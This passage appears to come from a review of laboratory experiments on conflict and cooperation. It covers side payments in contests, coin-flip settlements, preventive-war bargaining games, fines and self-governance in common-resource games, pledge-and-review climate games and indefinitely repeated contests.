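Responders rejected about 30 percent of the binding offers. The average rejected offer was 23.3 francs, while a contest in this treatment was worth only about 3.5 francs to each player, so a typical refusal cost the responder about 20 francs. Responders accepted 17 percent of offers below 20 francs, 69 percent of those between 20 and 40, and all of those above 40. People behave similarly in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Many refuse small shares,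 apparently because they find them unfair. Proposers in the contest seem to have expected such refusals, since their average offer was much closer to half the prize than to the 15 francs that theory predicts.

Some students may have preferred to fight. Those who made low binding offers as proposers also tended to reject more offers as responders. This fits the earlier evidence that many people want to win for its own sake.

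### Fewer contests or cheaper ones?

Pairs with non-binding offers avoided the contest in 78 of 540 cases, or 14 percent. The baseline does not show how many of them would have avoided it without an offer, because its rules forced every pair into the contest. A few responders might have stayed out even without payment.

Non-binding offers seem to have prevented some contests. Responders stayed out 9 percent of the time when the offer was below 20 francs, 33 percent when it was between 20 and 40, and 46 percent when it was higher. The computer matched players at random, so the more generous proposers are unlikely to have met more peaceful responders by chance. If responders who were offered nothing would have stayed out at most 9 percent of the time, the offers prevented between 5 and 14 contests in every hundred.

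Kimbrough and Sheremeta calculate that when offers were non-binding, 61 percent of the increase in earnings came from lower spending in the contests that still took place, and 39 percent came from avoided contests. When offers were binding, avoided contests accounted for 87 percent of the increase.

The fall in spending is less certain than the rise in earnings. If non-binding offers had no effect on spending, a difference as large as the one between 29.3 and 24.0 would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time. It is also unclear whether generosity caused the fall. Proposers who made larger offers did spend less in the contest, but responders who were offered nothing spent only about 24 or 25 francs, well below the baseline. Being able to choose whether to fight may have led some players to spend less even when no money changed hands.

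Proposers did not profit from making generous non-binding offers. Suppose a proposer offers 25 francs and the responder stays out a third of the time. When the responder stays out, the proposer keeps 35 francs. Otherwise, the proposer loses the 25 francs and enters a contest worth about 6. The proposer loses about 1 franc on average, and would have done better to offer nothing and fight. The pair as a whole gained from such offers, but the gain went to the responders, many of whom took the money and fought.

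Settlements that help both rivals can harm other people. Kimbrough and Sheremeta cite a US Federal Trade Commission estimate that payments to generic manufacturers delayed cheaper drugs by an average of 17 months and cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year.

### Earning the right to make the offer

In the 2013 experiment, the computer assigned the roles at random. Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2014), in *Why can’t we be friends?*, tested whether responders would respect a non-binding settlement more if the proposer had earned the prize. In one treatment, students took a ten-question general knowledge quiz and the higher-scoring half became proposers, while in the other, roles were assigned at random. Each treatment had 36 students, who kept the same role for all 30 rounds but changed partners. Responders in both treatments read in their instructions that they "may attempt to take" the prize from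 the proposer.

Pairs avoided the contest 23 percent of the time when proposers had earned their role in a quiz and 16 percent when proposers were chosen at random. One reason is that proposers who had earned the role kept making substantial offers. In the first ten rounds, the average offer was about 18 francs in both treatments. By the last ten, it had dropped to 7 francs among randomly chosen proposers but was still 16 among those who had earned the role. Responders also seem to have been somewhat more willing to stay out for a given offer if the proposer had earned the role, but the evidence is weaker, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time.

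The extra settlements with earned roles did not raise the players' earnings. Pairs earned an average of 18.4 francs with earned roles and 20.3 with random ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Proposers chosen at random spent less on fighting after a responder had accepted their money and attacked anyway than after a responder had rejected it. Proposers who had earned their role spent just as much in both cases, and this added spending offset what the pairs had saved by avoiding contests.

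Kimbrough and Sheremeta suggest that the quiz led proposers to expect responders to respect their claim to the prize, and that proposers retaliated when responders didn't. This remains a guess, because they did not ask the students what they expected. Earned roles usually have the opposite effect in ultimatum games, where proposers who have earned their position offer less and responders are more willing to accept it.

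### A coin flip that the loser could ignore

In *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, a 2013 working paper published in a journal in 2015, Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues studied a settlement that gave one player everything, unlike a side payment, which gives both players something. Pairs could flip a coin for a prize of 100 francs. If both players accepted the result, the winner took the prize. If either refused, they fought a lottery contest for it.

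Each player expects to earn 25 francs from the contest in equilibrium, so the loser of the flip gives up 25 francs by accepting the result. But the 198 students kept the same partner for 30 rounds, and if both partners always accepted the result, they would earn an average of 50 francs each per round, twice the expected contest payoff. In theory, the agreement should still fail, because the loser of the last flip has no reason to accept it, and the same reasoning then applies to every earlier round.

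In one treatment, every pair saw a coin flip. In another, the coin was flipped only if both players asked for it. In a third, both players also had to ask for it, and each then paid 5 francs. These are the results for rounds 5 to 29:

| Result | Automatic flip | Optional and free | Optional, 5 francs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that saw a flip | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Both accepted the result, if they saw a flip | 54% | 58% | 76% |
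| All rounds settled without a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Spending per player in a contest | 28.6 | 24.6 | 18.6 |

The losers accounted for almost all of the difference in compliance. They accepted the result 58 percent of the time when the flip was automatic, 61 percent when it was optional and free, and 78 percent when they had paid for it.

Losers did not comply significantly more often when the flip was optional and free than when it was automatic, so there is no clear evidence that people respect a procedure more because they chose it. Kimbrough and colleagues also considered whether losers complied because they feared revenge, but found no sign that winners of the flip fought harder than losers when a settlement broke down. Some losers may have accepted the result so as not to waste the 5-franc fee, though refusing would have earned them more than that.

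Kimbrough and colleagues favour the explanation that paying showed a willingness to cooperate. Players who meant to ignore a flip if they lost it were less likely to pay for one, and those who did pay could take their partner's payment as a sign of good faith.

The 5-franc fee would probably have been too small to be a credible sign between strangers. Suppose a player intends to accept the coin toss only after winning it, and the partner is honest. Half the time the player gets 100 francs, and otherwise enters a contest worth 25. After the fee, the player averages 57.5 francs, far more than the 25 from going straight to the contest. But a cheat could do this only until the partner stopped asking for the coin toss. The fee may therefore have been credible mainly because the partners would meet again.

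The fee also discouraged many players who would have kept the agreement. Per 100 rounds, when the optional flip was free, 71 pairs saw the coin, of which 41 settled and 30 did not. With the fee, 26 saw it, of which 20 settled and 6 did not. If the students in the two treatments were otherwise alike, the fee prevented 24 coin flips that would not have led to a settlement and 21 that would have. Yoder and Haynes found a similar trade-off when they raised the cost of early restraint.

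When the coin flip cost each player 5 francs, a pair that settled every round could earn at most 90 francs per round between them. Five pairs that never flipped the coin in these rounds earned more, because both players spent very little in the contest. The table lists these rounds as contests, although they were close to a truce.

### Why a promise of future payment fails

In the contests above, a player could break a settlement immediately. The commitment problem is different when a settlement requires payments over time and the balance of power is shifting. A country that is growing stronger may promise to treat its rival well, but once it is strong enough, it has no reason to keep the promise. The weakening rival may therefore prefer to fight while it can still win, which political scientists call a preventive war.

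Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), who had also run the arms-race experiment at Monash, turned this problem into a two-stage game in *Preventive Wars*, a working paper that a journal published in 2023. In each stage, a rising player divides 10 tokens with a declining player, who can accept the offer or fight. A fight at either stage costs each player 5 tokens and cancels any earlier division, and the winner takes all 20 tokens. The declining player has an 80 percent chance of winning a fight in the first stage but only a 30 percent chance in the second.

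To see why the players should fight, start with the second stage:

- Fighting in the second stage is worth 20 × 0.3 − 5 = 1 token to the declining player. If the declining player has already received at least 1 token, there is nothing to gain by fighting, so the rising player can keep all 10 of the second-stage tokens.
- The declining player can therefore count on nothing beyond the first-stage offer, which cannot exceed 10 tokens.
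- Fighting in the first stage is worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens. Since 11 is more than 10, the declining player should fight at once, however generous the offer.

The rising player expects 20 × 0.2 − 5 = −1 token from this war. Both players would be better off if the declining player received 12 tokens over the two stages and the rising player kept 8. But at least 2 of those 12 tokens would have to come in the second stage, when the rising player has no reason to hand them over. War breaks out even though both players know everything about the game and the rising player cannot start a war.

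A small change in the odds removes the problem. If the declining player's chance of winning in the first stage is 70 percent, fighting at once is worth 9 tokens, and the rising player can match that immediately. A binding offer for the second stage can also remove the problem, because the rising player's two offers together can then add up to 11 tokens or more.

### How often the declining player fought

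Abbink and colleagues ran seven treatments with 470 students in total in Nanjing. Each student played 20 rounds, changing partners and roles at random in all but one treatment. Early war means the declining player fought in the first stage. Earnings are in tokens per round and exclude the 5 tokens every player received at the start of each round.

| Treatment | Value of fighting at once | Early wars | Rising player earned | Declining player earned |
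|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | 56.6% | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| Smaller shift in power | 9 | 41.0% | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Binding future offer | 11 | 44.3% | 3.6 | 11.8 |
| Chat before each round | 11 | 28.9% | 6.4 | 10.4 |
| Same partner throughout | 11 | 37.4% | 5.6 | 10.1 |
| High cost of fighting | 7 | 26.8% | 5.8 | 9.0 |
| Low cost of fighting | 15 | 71.8% | 4.8 | 13.7 |

In theory, every game should end in early war in the baseline and in the treatments with chat, a fixed partner or a low cost of fighting, and no game should end that way in the other three treatments. The actual differences were much smaller, but each of those three differed significantly from the baseline in the expected direction. Chat and fixed partners also reduced the number of wars.

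Many players in the baseline kept the peace even though fighting was worth slightly more on average. A player who fought had an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 tokens and a 20 percent chance of losing 5, for an average gain of 11 tokens. That was only one token, or about 3 US cents, more than an offer of 10, and anyone who disliked risk might well have preferred the certain 10. Rising players offered the full 10 tokens in 54 percent of the baseline games, and declining players fought in 47 percent of those games. When the offer was below 9, declining players fought 69 percent of the time.

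The theory's predictions about promises were more accurate. In the baseline, rising players had to announce how much they planned to offer in the second stage, but they could change their minds. These announcements had no detectable effect on whether declining players fought. When the game reached the second stage, rising players offered only about half a token on average.

### Why binding offers disappointed

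A binding offer reduced the rate of early war from 56.6 to 44.3 percent. In theory, it should have eliminated early war, but it did not, partly because rising players often offered too little. In 42 percent of games, the rising player's two offers added up to less than the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from fighting, and 60 percent of those games ended in early war.

Low offers explain only part of the failure. When the offers added up to 11 or more, declining players still fought 32 percent of the time. If rising players had always offered enough and declining players had kept refusing at that rate, the rate of early war would have fallen from 44 to about 32 percent. Most of the remaining wars would therefore have been refusals of offers that were at least as good as fighting.

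Rising players did not earn more when they could bind themselves. Their earnings went from 3.7 tokens to 3.6, while declining players' earnings rose from 10.2 to 11.8. Some rising players offered more than they needed to, and others offered too little and ended up in a war.

Binding offers worked much better in the side-payment experiment than in Nanjing: 32 percent of pairs fought when offers were binding, compared with 86 percent when they were not. The games differ in many ways, but the value of an even split probably matters a great deal. In the side-payment experiment, half of the prize was 30 francs, about twice what a responder could expect from the contest even in theory, so an even split was fair and clearly better than fighting. In Nanjing, an even split gave the declining player 10 tokens, slightly less than the 11 that a war was worth. The rising player therefore had to accept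 less than half to satisfy a declining player who cared only about money. Rising players may have found this unfair, or may not have realised that it was necessary.

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, also used laboratory bargaining games to study shifting power, and found that the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. *Rationalist Causes of War* (Quek 2013), a doctoral thesis at MIT, reports further experiments with three ways of enforcing agreements, each of which reduced the risk of conflict. Making promises enforceable helped in both the Nanjing and MIT experiments, though the Nanjing results suggest that it may help only modestly if players don't know what to promise.

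Quek also found no significant difference in conflict between players with and without private information when power was shifting, though this does not prove that private information has no effect. The result fits the logic of the Nanjing game, in which both sides know everything and should fight anyway. A mediator or inspector who reveals hidden facts would not solve that problem, because the declining player is not mistaken about the rival's strength.

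### What chat did

In the chat treatment, the two players could type freely to each other for two minutes before each round. Early war fell to 28.9 percent, about half the baseline rate, although the messages were not binding. The rate with binding offers was higher, at 44.3 percent, but Abbink and colleagues compared each treatment with the baseline and did not report a test between the two, so their results do not establish that chat works better than a binding offer. They did compare chat with a fixed partner and found no significant difference.

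Chat helped the players settle on an equal division. Rising players usually offered either 10 tokens in the first stage, implying none in the second, or 5 in the first stage with another 5 to follow in the second. Both plans give each player 10 tokens in total. In their messages, many pairs agreed on one of these two plans.

Declining players who were offered 5 tokens fought 66 percent of the time in the baseline but only 31 percent of the time after a chat, not much more than the 23 percent who fought after an offer of 10. A player who accepts 5 tokens in the first stage has to trust the rising player to hand over the other 5 later, when the rising player could keep them without risk.

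The announced plans for the second stage still had no detectable effect in the chat treatment. Abbink and colleagues conclude that chat did not work by making players more confident that these plans would be carried out. But it is hard to explain why so many players accepted 5 tokens if they did not expect more. Perhaps they relied on what they had agreed in the chat and learned nothing new from the formal announcement.

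In the Nanjing experiment, the same players could both announce a number and talk, and only the talk made a difference. Similarly, in the experiments by Charness and Khan, free conversation seemed to bind players more than a preset statement. In a conversation, players can explain why a division is fair, ask for a commitment and respond to doubts, which they cannot do by announcing a number. The Nanjing experiment did not test which of these mattered.

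Declining players earned about the same with chat (10.4 tokens) as without it (10.2), while rising players' average earnings increased from 3.7 to 6.4 with chat. Avoiding wars saved the cost of fighting, and nearly all of the saving went to the rising players, whom wars hurt most.

Keeping the same partner had a similar but smaller effect on earnings. In that treatment, players also kept the same role for all 20 rounds, so a rising player who honored a generous promise could hope that the declining player would not fight next time. Declining players were more likely to fight if they had fought the same partner in earlier rounds.

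### Changing the cost of war

When fighting cost little, declining players often rejected an equal split. Abbink and colleagues lowered the cost of fighting from 5 tokens to 1, which raised the value of an early war to 15 tokens. Declining players then fought 65 percent of the time when offered an equal split of 10 tokens, and were about as likely to fight after a lower offer. The appeal of fairness in the baseline therefore seems to have depended on fighting being worth only slightly more than an equal share.

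When the cost was 9 tokens, an early war was worth 7 to declining players. They fought in only 8 percent of the games in which they were offered 10, but were much more likely to fight if offered less, even though any offer above 7 was better than fighting. Some may have wanted to punish an unfair offer. Rising players learned to offer the full 10 tokens almost every time, and by the later rounds early wars had nearly disappeared.

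This result suggests that destructive weapons can keep the peace, but players did not earn the most in the treatment with the fewest wars. When fighting cost each player 1 token, 72 percent of games ended in early war, and a pair earned an average of 18.5 tokens out of 20. When it cost 9 tokens, only 27 percent of games ended in early war, but a pair earned an average of 14.8 tokens because each war destroyed 18. Most of these high-cost wars took place in the early rounds, when players were still learning, and a real nuclear power could not learn by fighting repeated wars.

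Making war cheap raised the declining player's earnings from 10.2 tokens in the baseline to 13.7, but the rising player's only from 3.7 to 4.8. A declining power therefore has more reason than a rising one to want war to be cheap.

In these treatments, the experimenters fixed the speed at which power shifted. Dong and Huang's registered follow-up, *Economic Integration, Sanctions, and Preventive War* (2026), makes that speed depend on how closely the two economies are tied. Closer ties increase the total amount to be divided but also strengthen the rising player faster. The declining player can slow this shift with economic sanctions, which do more damage when the ties are closer. Dong and Huang expect preventive wars at a medium level of integration, where power shifts quickly but sanctions are still weak. At a high level, they expect the threat of severe sanctions to restrain the rising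 player and keep the peace.

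## Penalties for breaking an agreement

Unlike a binding agreement, a penalty works only if someone notices a violation and punishes the violator. In experiments, many players have paid to punish others, but fines alone have had little effect. Fines have worked better in groups that first discussed what everyone should do.

### How large a penalty has to be

Cheating does not pay if the chance of detection (*p*) times the penalty (*F*) is greater than the gain from cheating (*g*):

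*pF* > *g*.

In Duffy and Feltovich's prisoner's dilemma, a player gains 10 points by arming against an unarmed rival. Suppose an inspector catches half of all violations. A fine of 15 points is too small, because it costs a cheat only 7.5 points on average. A fine of 25 costs 12.5 on average, which is enough. If the rival is also arming, the gain from arming is 30 points instead of 10, so the fine has to be three times as large. The fine must exceed these amounts:

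| Chance of detection | Rival does not arm | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 30 |
| 50% | 20 | 60 |
| 25% | 40 | 120 |
| 10% | 100 | 300 |

In principle, a severe penalty can make up for weak detection, but players cannot pay more than they have. If the fine is limited to what the player earned in that round, a player can lose at most 80 points after arming alone and 40 after both have armed. To deter arming, the chance of detection must then be above 12.5 percent when the other player does not arm and above 75 percent when the other player does.

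A refundable deposit makes a large penalty easier to collect, because each player hands over the money before the game and gets it back unless an inspector catches them cheating. The condition for deterrence is the same as for a penalty collected afterwards. A deposit also costs honest players less than a fee does. In the coin-flip experiment by Kimbrough and colleagues, the 5-franc fee put off many players who would have kept the agreement, because they lost the money whether or not they cheated.

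Compliant players can also lose a deposit if the inspector makes mistakes. If the inspector wrongly flags a compliant player with probability *q*, cheating raises the risk of a penalty only by *p* − *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*F* > *g*. In the earlier example, where the inspector detects 90 percent of cheaters and wrongly flags 10 percent of compliant players, a fine of just over 12.5 points is enough to deter cheating that gains 10 points, and compliant players lose about 1.25 points each on average.

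If inspections are much less accurate, the agreement may not be worth having. When they catch only 13 percent of violations and still flag 10 percent of compliant players, the fine has to exceed 333 points to deter violations. Compliant players then lose more than 33 points on average, if nobody receives the fines. Mutual restraint is worth only 30 points more than mutual arming, so both players would be better off without the agreement.

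### A resource that people overuse

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) tested whether groups can enforce their own agreements. The title alludes to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that agreements are only words unless someone has the power to enforce them.

The subjects played in groups of eight for 20 to 30 rounds. In each round, every player divided 10 tokens (25 in some sessions) between two markets. One paid a fixed 5 cents per token. The other worked like a fishery, where each extra boat reduces the catch of the rest. If the group put *X* tokens into this second market, it paid out 23*X* − 0.25*X*² cents, divided among the players in proportion to the tokens each had put in.

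The eight players earn the most as a group when they put a total of 36 tokens into the shared resource. In equilibrium, self-interested players put in 8 each, or 64 in total. With 10 tokens each to spend, they each earn 66 cents a round in equilibrium, instead of the 91 cents they would earn at 36 tokens. If all eight agree to put in 4 tokens each, they each earn 90 cents. A player who breaks that agreement and puts in all 10 earns $1.35 and costs each of the others 6 cents.

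This game is about overuse of a shared resource. Unlike in a race, nobody wins a prize, players who hold back do not become easier to attack, and some use of the resource is good for everyone. The temptation is similar, though, because a player who puts in *x* of the *X* tokens receives *x*/*X* of the total return, and in a lottery contest the same fraction is a player's chance of winning. The main difference is that the prize in a contest is fixed, while the total return from the resource depends on how much the players put in. In both games, part of what a player gains by putting in more is lost by the others, and all would gain if everyone put in less. The resource experiments are therefore useful evidence on how people handle the temptation to cheat, but they leave out the fear of falling behind.

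### Talk, fines, or both

Ostrom and colleagues measured how much more a group earned from the resource than the same tokens would have earned in the safe market. They expressed this gain as a percentage of the maximum possible gain. In equilibrium, the figure is about 40 percent. Without communication or fines, groups with 10 tokens per player got 37 percent. Groups with 25 tokens per player, who could do more damage, got −3 percent, slightly worse than if they had put every token in the safe market.

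In some sessions, players sat in a circle and talked before each round, then decided privately. Afterwards they saw only the group's total, so they could tell that someone had cheated but not who. With 10 tokens each, they earned nearly 100 percent of the maximum and exceeded the agreed amount only 19 times out of 368. As Ostrom (2005) recounts, players scolded the unknown cheat, whom one called a "scumbucket", and those who had broken their promise tended to return to the agreed level.

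Ostrom and colleagues tested fines only in groups with 25 tokens per player, where cheating was more common. After ten rounds without fines, players could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to take 10 to 80 cents from another player. They could now see how much each person had put in. These are the results with 25 tokens:

| Condition | Share of maximum gain | After fees and fines | Defection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
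| No talk, no fines | −3% | – | – |
| Talk before every round, no fines | 62% | – | 13% |
| Fines, no talk | 39% | No net gain | – |
| One discussion, then fines set by the experimenters | 85% | 69% | – |
| One discussion, group adopted its own fines | 93% | – | 4% |
| One discussion, group did not adopt fines | 56% | – | 42% |

Players who could fine each other but not talk did no better than the equilibrium, even before subtracting the cost of the fines. Some of their improvement may have come from practice, because groups with 25 tokens moved towards the equilibrium in later rounds even without fines. Fines can make people regret putting in too much, but a group that hasn't discussed the matter has no agreed limit.

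Groups that had one discussion followed by fines earned 69 percent after costs, only slightly more than the 62 percent earned by groups that talked repeatedly without fines. Results varied considerably among groups that talked, so this is weak evidence that fines work better than repeated talk.

The most successful groups chose their own penalties. Ostrom and colleagues brought back people who had already played the game with fines and let them decide how much to invest, whether to allow fines, and how large the fines should be. Four of the six groups adopted fines, ranging from 10 cents to $1.

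The smallest of these fines could deter only minor cheating. If everyone has agreed to put in 4 tokens, a player with 25 tokens gains about 9 cents by putting in 5, but 81 cents by putting in 22. The experimenters paid out half of these amounts. A single 10-cent fine would cancel the first gain but not the second. Since players in these groups defected only 4 percent of the time, they probably also cared about keeping their word or about what the others thought of them.

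It is unclear how much of the success came from the fines. With only six groups, the difference between those that adopted fines and those that did not may reflect the people in them. Groups that could agree on a fine may also have kept a promise without one.

Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, also studied a shared resource and found that non-binding agreements were significantly more effective than fines. Letting players fine each other did not increase cooperation or the yield from the resource, whether or not they could also talk. Fines achieved little without talk in both experiments, but the results differ on whether fines help groups that can talk.

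### Who punishes, and whom

Punishing a cheat costs the punisher money and benefits everyone else, including other cheats. Ostrom (2000) explains in *Crowding out Citizenship* that enforcing a rule is therefore a social dilemma of its own, and standard theory predicts that self-interested players will leave enforcement to others. Subjects in the resource experiment nevertheless paid to fine people who overused the resource, and did so more often when the fee was low or the fine was large compared with the fee. Ostrom attributes this to anger at people who do not do their share.

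Angry players may punish someone even when they don't profit from it, but they may also punish the wrong person. Players mostly fined those who had put in the most tokens, but some who had been fined retaliated against those who had put in the least, apparently suspecting them of having imposed the fines.

Misdirected fines weaken deterrence in the same way as false alarms, because cooperating no longer keeps a player safe from punishment.

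If one player in a two-player race breaks an agreement, only the other can punish them. A player who profits from punishing a rival has a reason to make false accusations, and a player who is already ahead may be able to ignore the penalty or retaliate. In the group of eight, six other people could judge a dispute between any two players. An agreement between only two players would need an outsider to judge disputes.

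Threatening a fine can also reduce goodwill. Ostrom describes an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach in which an investor could send up to 10 units of money to a trustee. The experimenters tripled this amount, and the trustee decided how much to return. The investor also stated how much they wanted back. In one condition, the investor could threaten to deduct 4 units from the trustee's earnings for returning less than that.

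When investors had no way to threaten a fine, 19 of 24 trustees returned something. When investors had that option, only 19 of 45 trustees did. Trustees returned the most to investors who could have threatened a fine but chose not to, and the least to those who threatened one and demanded a large return. Fehr and Rockenbach suggest that trustees saw the restraint as fair and the threat as hostile.

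The fine was also too small to enforce a high demand. If an investor sent 10 units and asked for 20 of the resulting 30 back, a trustee who returned nothing kept the 20 and paid a fine of 4. The experiment shows that a weak threat can be worse than none, but a fine large enough to outweigh the gain might have worked.

Ostrom cites research by Bruno Frey and Reto Jegen suggesting that outside interventions weaken people's own motivation when they feel controlled and strengthen it when they feel supported. This may help explain why fines backfired in the trust game, where one player threatened the other, but not in the groups that adopted rules for everyone. But the two games also differ in many other ways.

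### Agreeing to be punishable

When no authority can impose penalties on the rivals, they face penalties only if they consent to them. A player who plans to cheat has a reason to refuse, but an honest player may also refuse for fear of being the only one to accept. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose one player accepts a fine large enough to make arming unprofitable, and the other doesn't. The first player stays unarmed, the second arms, and the first gets 10 points instead of the 40 it would get if both armed.

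A participation threshold removes this danger because the agreement takes effect only if enough parties sign. If both players have to sign, a player who signs alone loses nothing, because the agreement is void and both arm as before. If both sign, each gets 70 instead of 40. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing, provided that detection is reliable and the penalty is large enough.

With more players, say five, and a threshold of four signatures, a player who expects the other four to sign may prefer to stay out and take advantage of their restraint. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation but lets any one player block the agreement, and a player who expects to win the race or who gains from the present situation may do so. Compensation could persuade such a player to sign, but in the Nanjing experiment on preventive war, players often offered too little even when their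 offers were binding.

The two resource groups that did not adopt fines earned 56 percent of the maximum, compared with 93 percent for the groups that did. But the members of the two groups without fines all had the same number of tokens and the same chances of earning money, which is often not true of rivals in a race. Ostrom notes that when some players have more tokens than others, they may fail to agree on a rule because they can't agree on what would be fair.

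### Disapproval instead of fines

The Paris Agreement on climate change relies on review instead of fines. Each country sets its own pledge, and others then examine whether the country has kept it. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) tested a similar procedure on 195 students in Magdeburg.

The students played in groups of five. Each had 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each, and could keep them or contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip paid each player €0.05. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each player lost €20. Each additional chip beyond 50 reduced the chance of this loss by 2 percentage points, until it reached zero at 100 chips.

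Once the group has contributed 50 chips, each additional red chip costs its contributor €1. It returns an average of only €0.45 to that player, including the value of a lower risk of losing €20, but €2.25 to the group. Players who care only about their own earnings should therefore keep all their chips. Including a further €19 that they could not contribute, each player would end up with €14.50 if nobody contributed and €24 if everyone contributed everything.

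Each group first chose a target, the median of its members' proposals. The players then pledged individual amounts and contributed in two stages. They could see everyone's pledges and contributions, but the pledges were not binding. In the three treatments with review, players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or after the final contributions. Everyone saw the average grades, which did not affect earnings.

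In every treatment, the average pledge was below the average target, and the average contribution was below the average pledge. Review significantly raised targets when it came after the pledges or at the end. Pledges were higher in all three review treatments, though the evidence for this was somewhat weaker. Review did not significantly raise contributions when it came after the pledges or between the two stages.

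Players contributed most when they knew that the others would grade them at the end. The average contribution was about 69 chips, 19 percent more than the 58 or so without review, but a difference this large would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time. The chance of the €20 loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. Each treatment had only nine or ten groups, and their contributions varied widely, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

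Partial cooperation could be worse than none. A group that contributed 58 chips, including all its black ones, could expect an average of €13.50 per player, €1 less than if nobody had contributed. At 69 chips, the expected average was €16.25. A group just past the threshold can therefore gain a lot by contributing more, even if it is still far from full cooperation.

All the groups that contributed a lot had pledged a lot, but some groups with high pledges contributed little. Players who made low pledges almost always contributed little, so a low pledge predicted contributions more reliably than a high one.

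The students' grades reflected this once they could see what others had done. Before anyone had contributed, larger pledges earned better grades. Between the two stages, only contributions affected the grades. At the end, among students who had contributed the same amount, those who had pledged more received worse grades, presumably because they had fallen further short of their pledges. Students also gave themselves better grades than others gave them.

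Disapproval seems to have been more effective in the resource experiment, where players who had broken a promise tended to comply after being scolded. Those players talked face to face before every round and had many rounds to change their behaviour. The Magdeburg students exchanged grades once, without talking. When the grades came at the end, nobody could respond by contributing more.

Cherry, Kallbekken and colleagues (2021) also found in *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* that pledge and review failed to improve cooperation, though it could act as a safeguard. Letting groups start with an easier task did not improve cooperation or build greater trust either. Pledge and review has been more successful as a form of bargaining. In one such experiment, it raised efficiency, possibly because players who were willing to cooperate if others did could test their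 partners without risk.

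## Repeated rivalry and the value of future cooperation

Rivals who expect to meet again can punish each other without a fine or a contract, because either can go back to competing. In an experiment in Nanjing, students who kept the same partner fought fewer preventive wars. In theory, the threat of renewed competition can sustain a complete truce in a lottery contest if the contest is likely enough to continue, but most players in experiments have not reached such a truce. A longer future can even make fighting more attractive if the winner of one round keeps an advantage in the next.

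### How long the future has to be

Suppose two equal players compete for a prize *V* in every round. If they keep a truce and spend nothing, each has an even chance of winning and expects *V*/2 per round. A player who spends a tiny amount against an idle rival earns almost all of *V*, so cheating once gains about *V*/2. Both players then play the equilibrium of the one-round contest, in which each spends *V*/4 and expects to earn *V*/4. In each later round, the cheater therefore earns *V*/4 less than under the truce, so cheating gains nothing if the players can expect at least two more rounds.

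If the continuation probability is always *δ*, the expected number of later rounds is *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + …, which equals *δ*/(1 − *δ*). The truce can hold if

(*V*/4) × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *V*/2,

which means that *δ* must be at least 2/3, whatever the size of the prize.

Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2018), in *Indefinitely Repeated Contests*, used this reasoning to design an experiment with a prize of 120. Their threshold was slightly lower, at 0.663, because players could bid only whole numbers and so had to spend at least 1 to cheat. They also show that a partial truce needs a smaller continuation probability. With a prize of 100, their formula gives these figures:

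| Each player agrees to spend | Each earns if both comply | Most a cheat can earn | Continuation probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Almost 100 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 49 | 81 | 0.57 |
| 9 | 41 | 49 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 34 | 36 | 0.18 |

Two players who each spend 9 instead of 25 keep most of the benefit of a full truce, and a cheat gains only 8.

The 2/3 condition assumes that both players see exactly what the other has spent after each round. If a player can cheat unnoticed for two rounds, they can take the prize twice, and the continuation probability must be at least 0.82 to sustain cooperation. False signals also make cooperation harder, as the Nottingham experiment with accidental defections showed.

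The condition also assumes that the truce never resumes after a violation. If the players resume it after three rounds of competition, the probability of another round has to be at least 0.81. Two rounds of competition are too few to deter cheating, however likely the game is to continue, because the cheat loses less in them than the *V*/2 gained by cheating.

Finally, a truce is harder to sustain when the players are unequal. Suppose two players compete for a prize of 100 and one player's spending counts double. In equilibrium, each spends 22, and the stronger player expects to earn 44 and the weaker one 11. A truce with even odds of winning gives the stronger player only about 6 more per round, so the continuation probability has to be at least 0.9 for the truce to hold. If the truce gave the stronger player a 60 percent chance of the prize, a continuation probability of 0.72 would be enough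 for both players.

Even when all these conditions hold, a truce is possible but not guaranteed. Spending *V*/4 in every round is also an equilibrium, because neither player gains by holding back alone. And if both players know which round is the last, the truce breaks down from that round backwards, as in the Monash arms race.

### Less waste, but no truce

Brookins and colleagues tested the theory on 240 participants at Chapman University in California. Each person played ten matches, every one against a new rival. In some sessions, a match continued after each round with probability 0.5, which is too low to sustain a full truce, and matches lasted two rounds on average. In others, the probability was 0.8, which is high enough, and matches lasted five rounds on average. In further sessions, the length was fixed at two or five rounds. The players saw each other's spending after every round.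 Some competed in a lottery for the whole prize, and others divided it in proportion to their spending. In both cases, the one-round equilibrium was for each player to spend 30 units.

In the published article, *Indefinitely repeated contests* (2021), players spent less when they expected a longer match, though the difference shrank as they gained experience. They also spent less when the end was uncertain than when the number of rounds was fixed. The working paper had concluded that the data supported neither prediction, so both effects seem fragile. These are the average amounts that players spent in the first round of each match, according to the working paper:

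| Prize rule | Continuation probability 0.5 | Continuation probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 43 | 32 |
| Shared prize | 52 | 40 |

The players with the higher probability also had more practice, playing 51 rounds by the end of the session compared with 20 for the others. Brookins and colleagues therefore estimated the gap between the two groups after the same number of rounds. Under the lottery, it shrank from about 12 units at the start to nothing by round 18, but with a shared prize it grew from about 7 units to almost 10.

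Even with the higher probability of another round, players in the lottery spent slightly more on average than 30, the equilibrium for a single round. The longer expected future only brought average spending down towards that level, though some pairs may have cooperated while others overspent.

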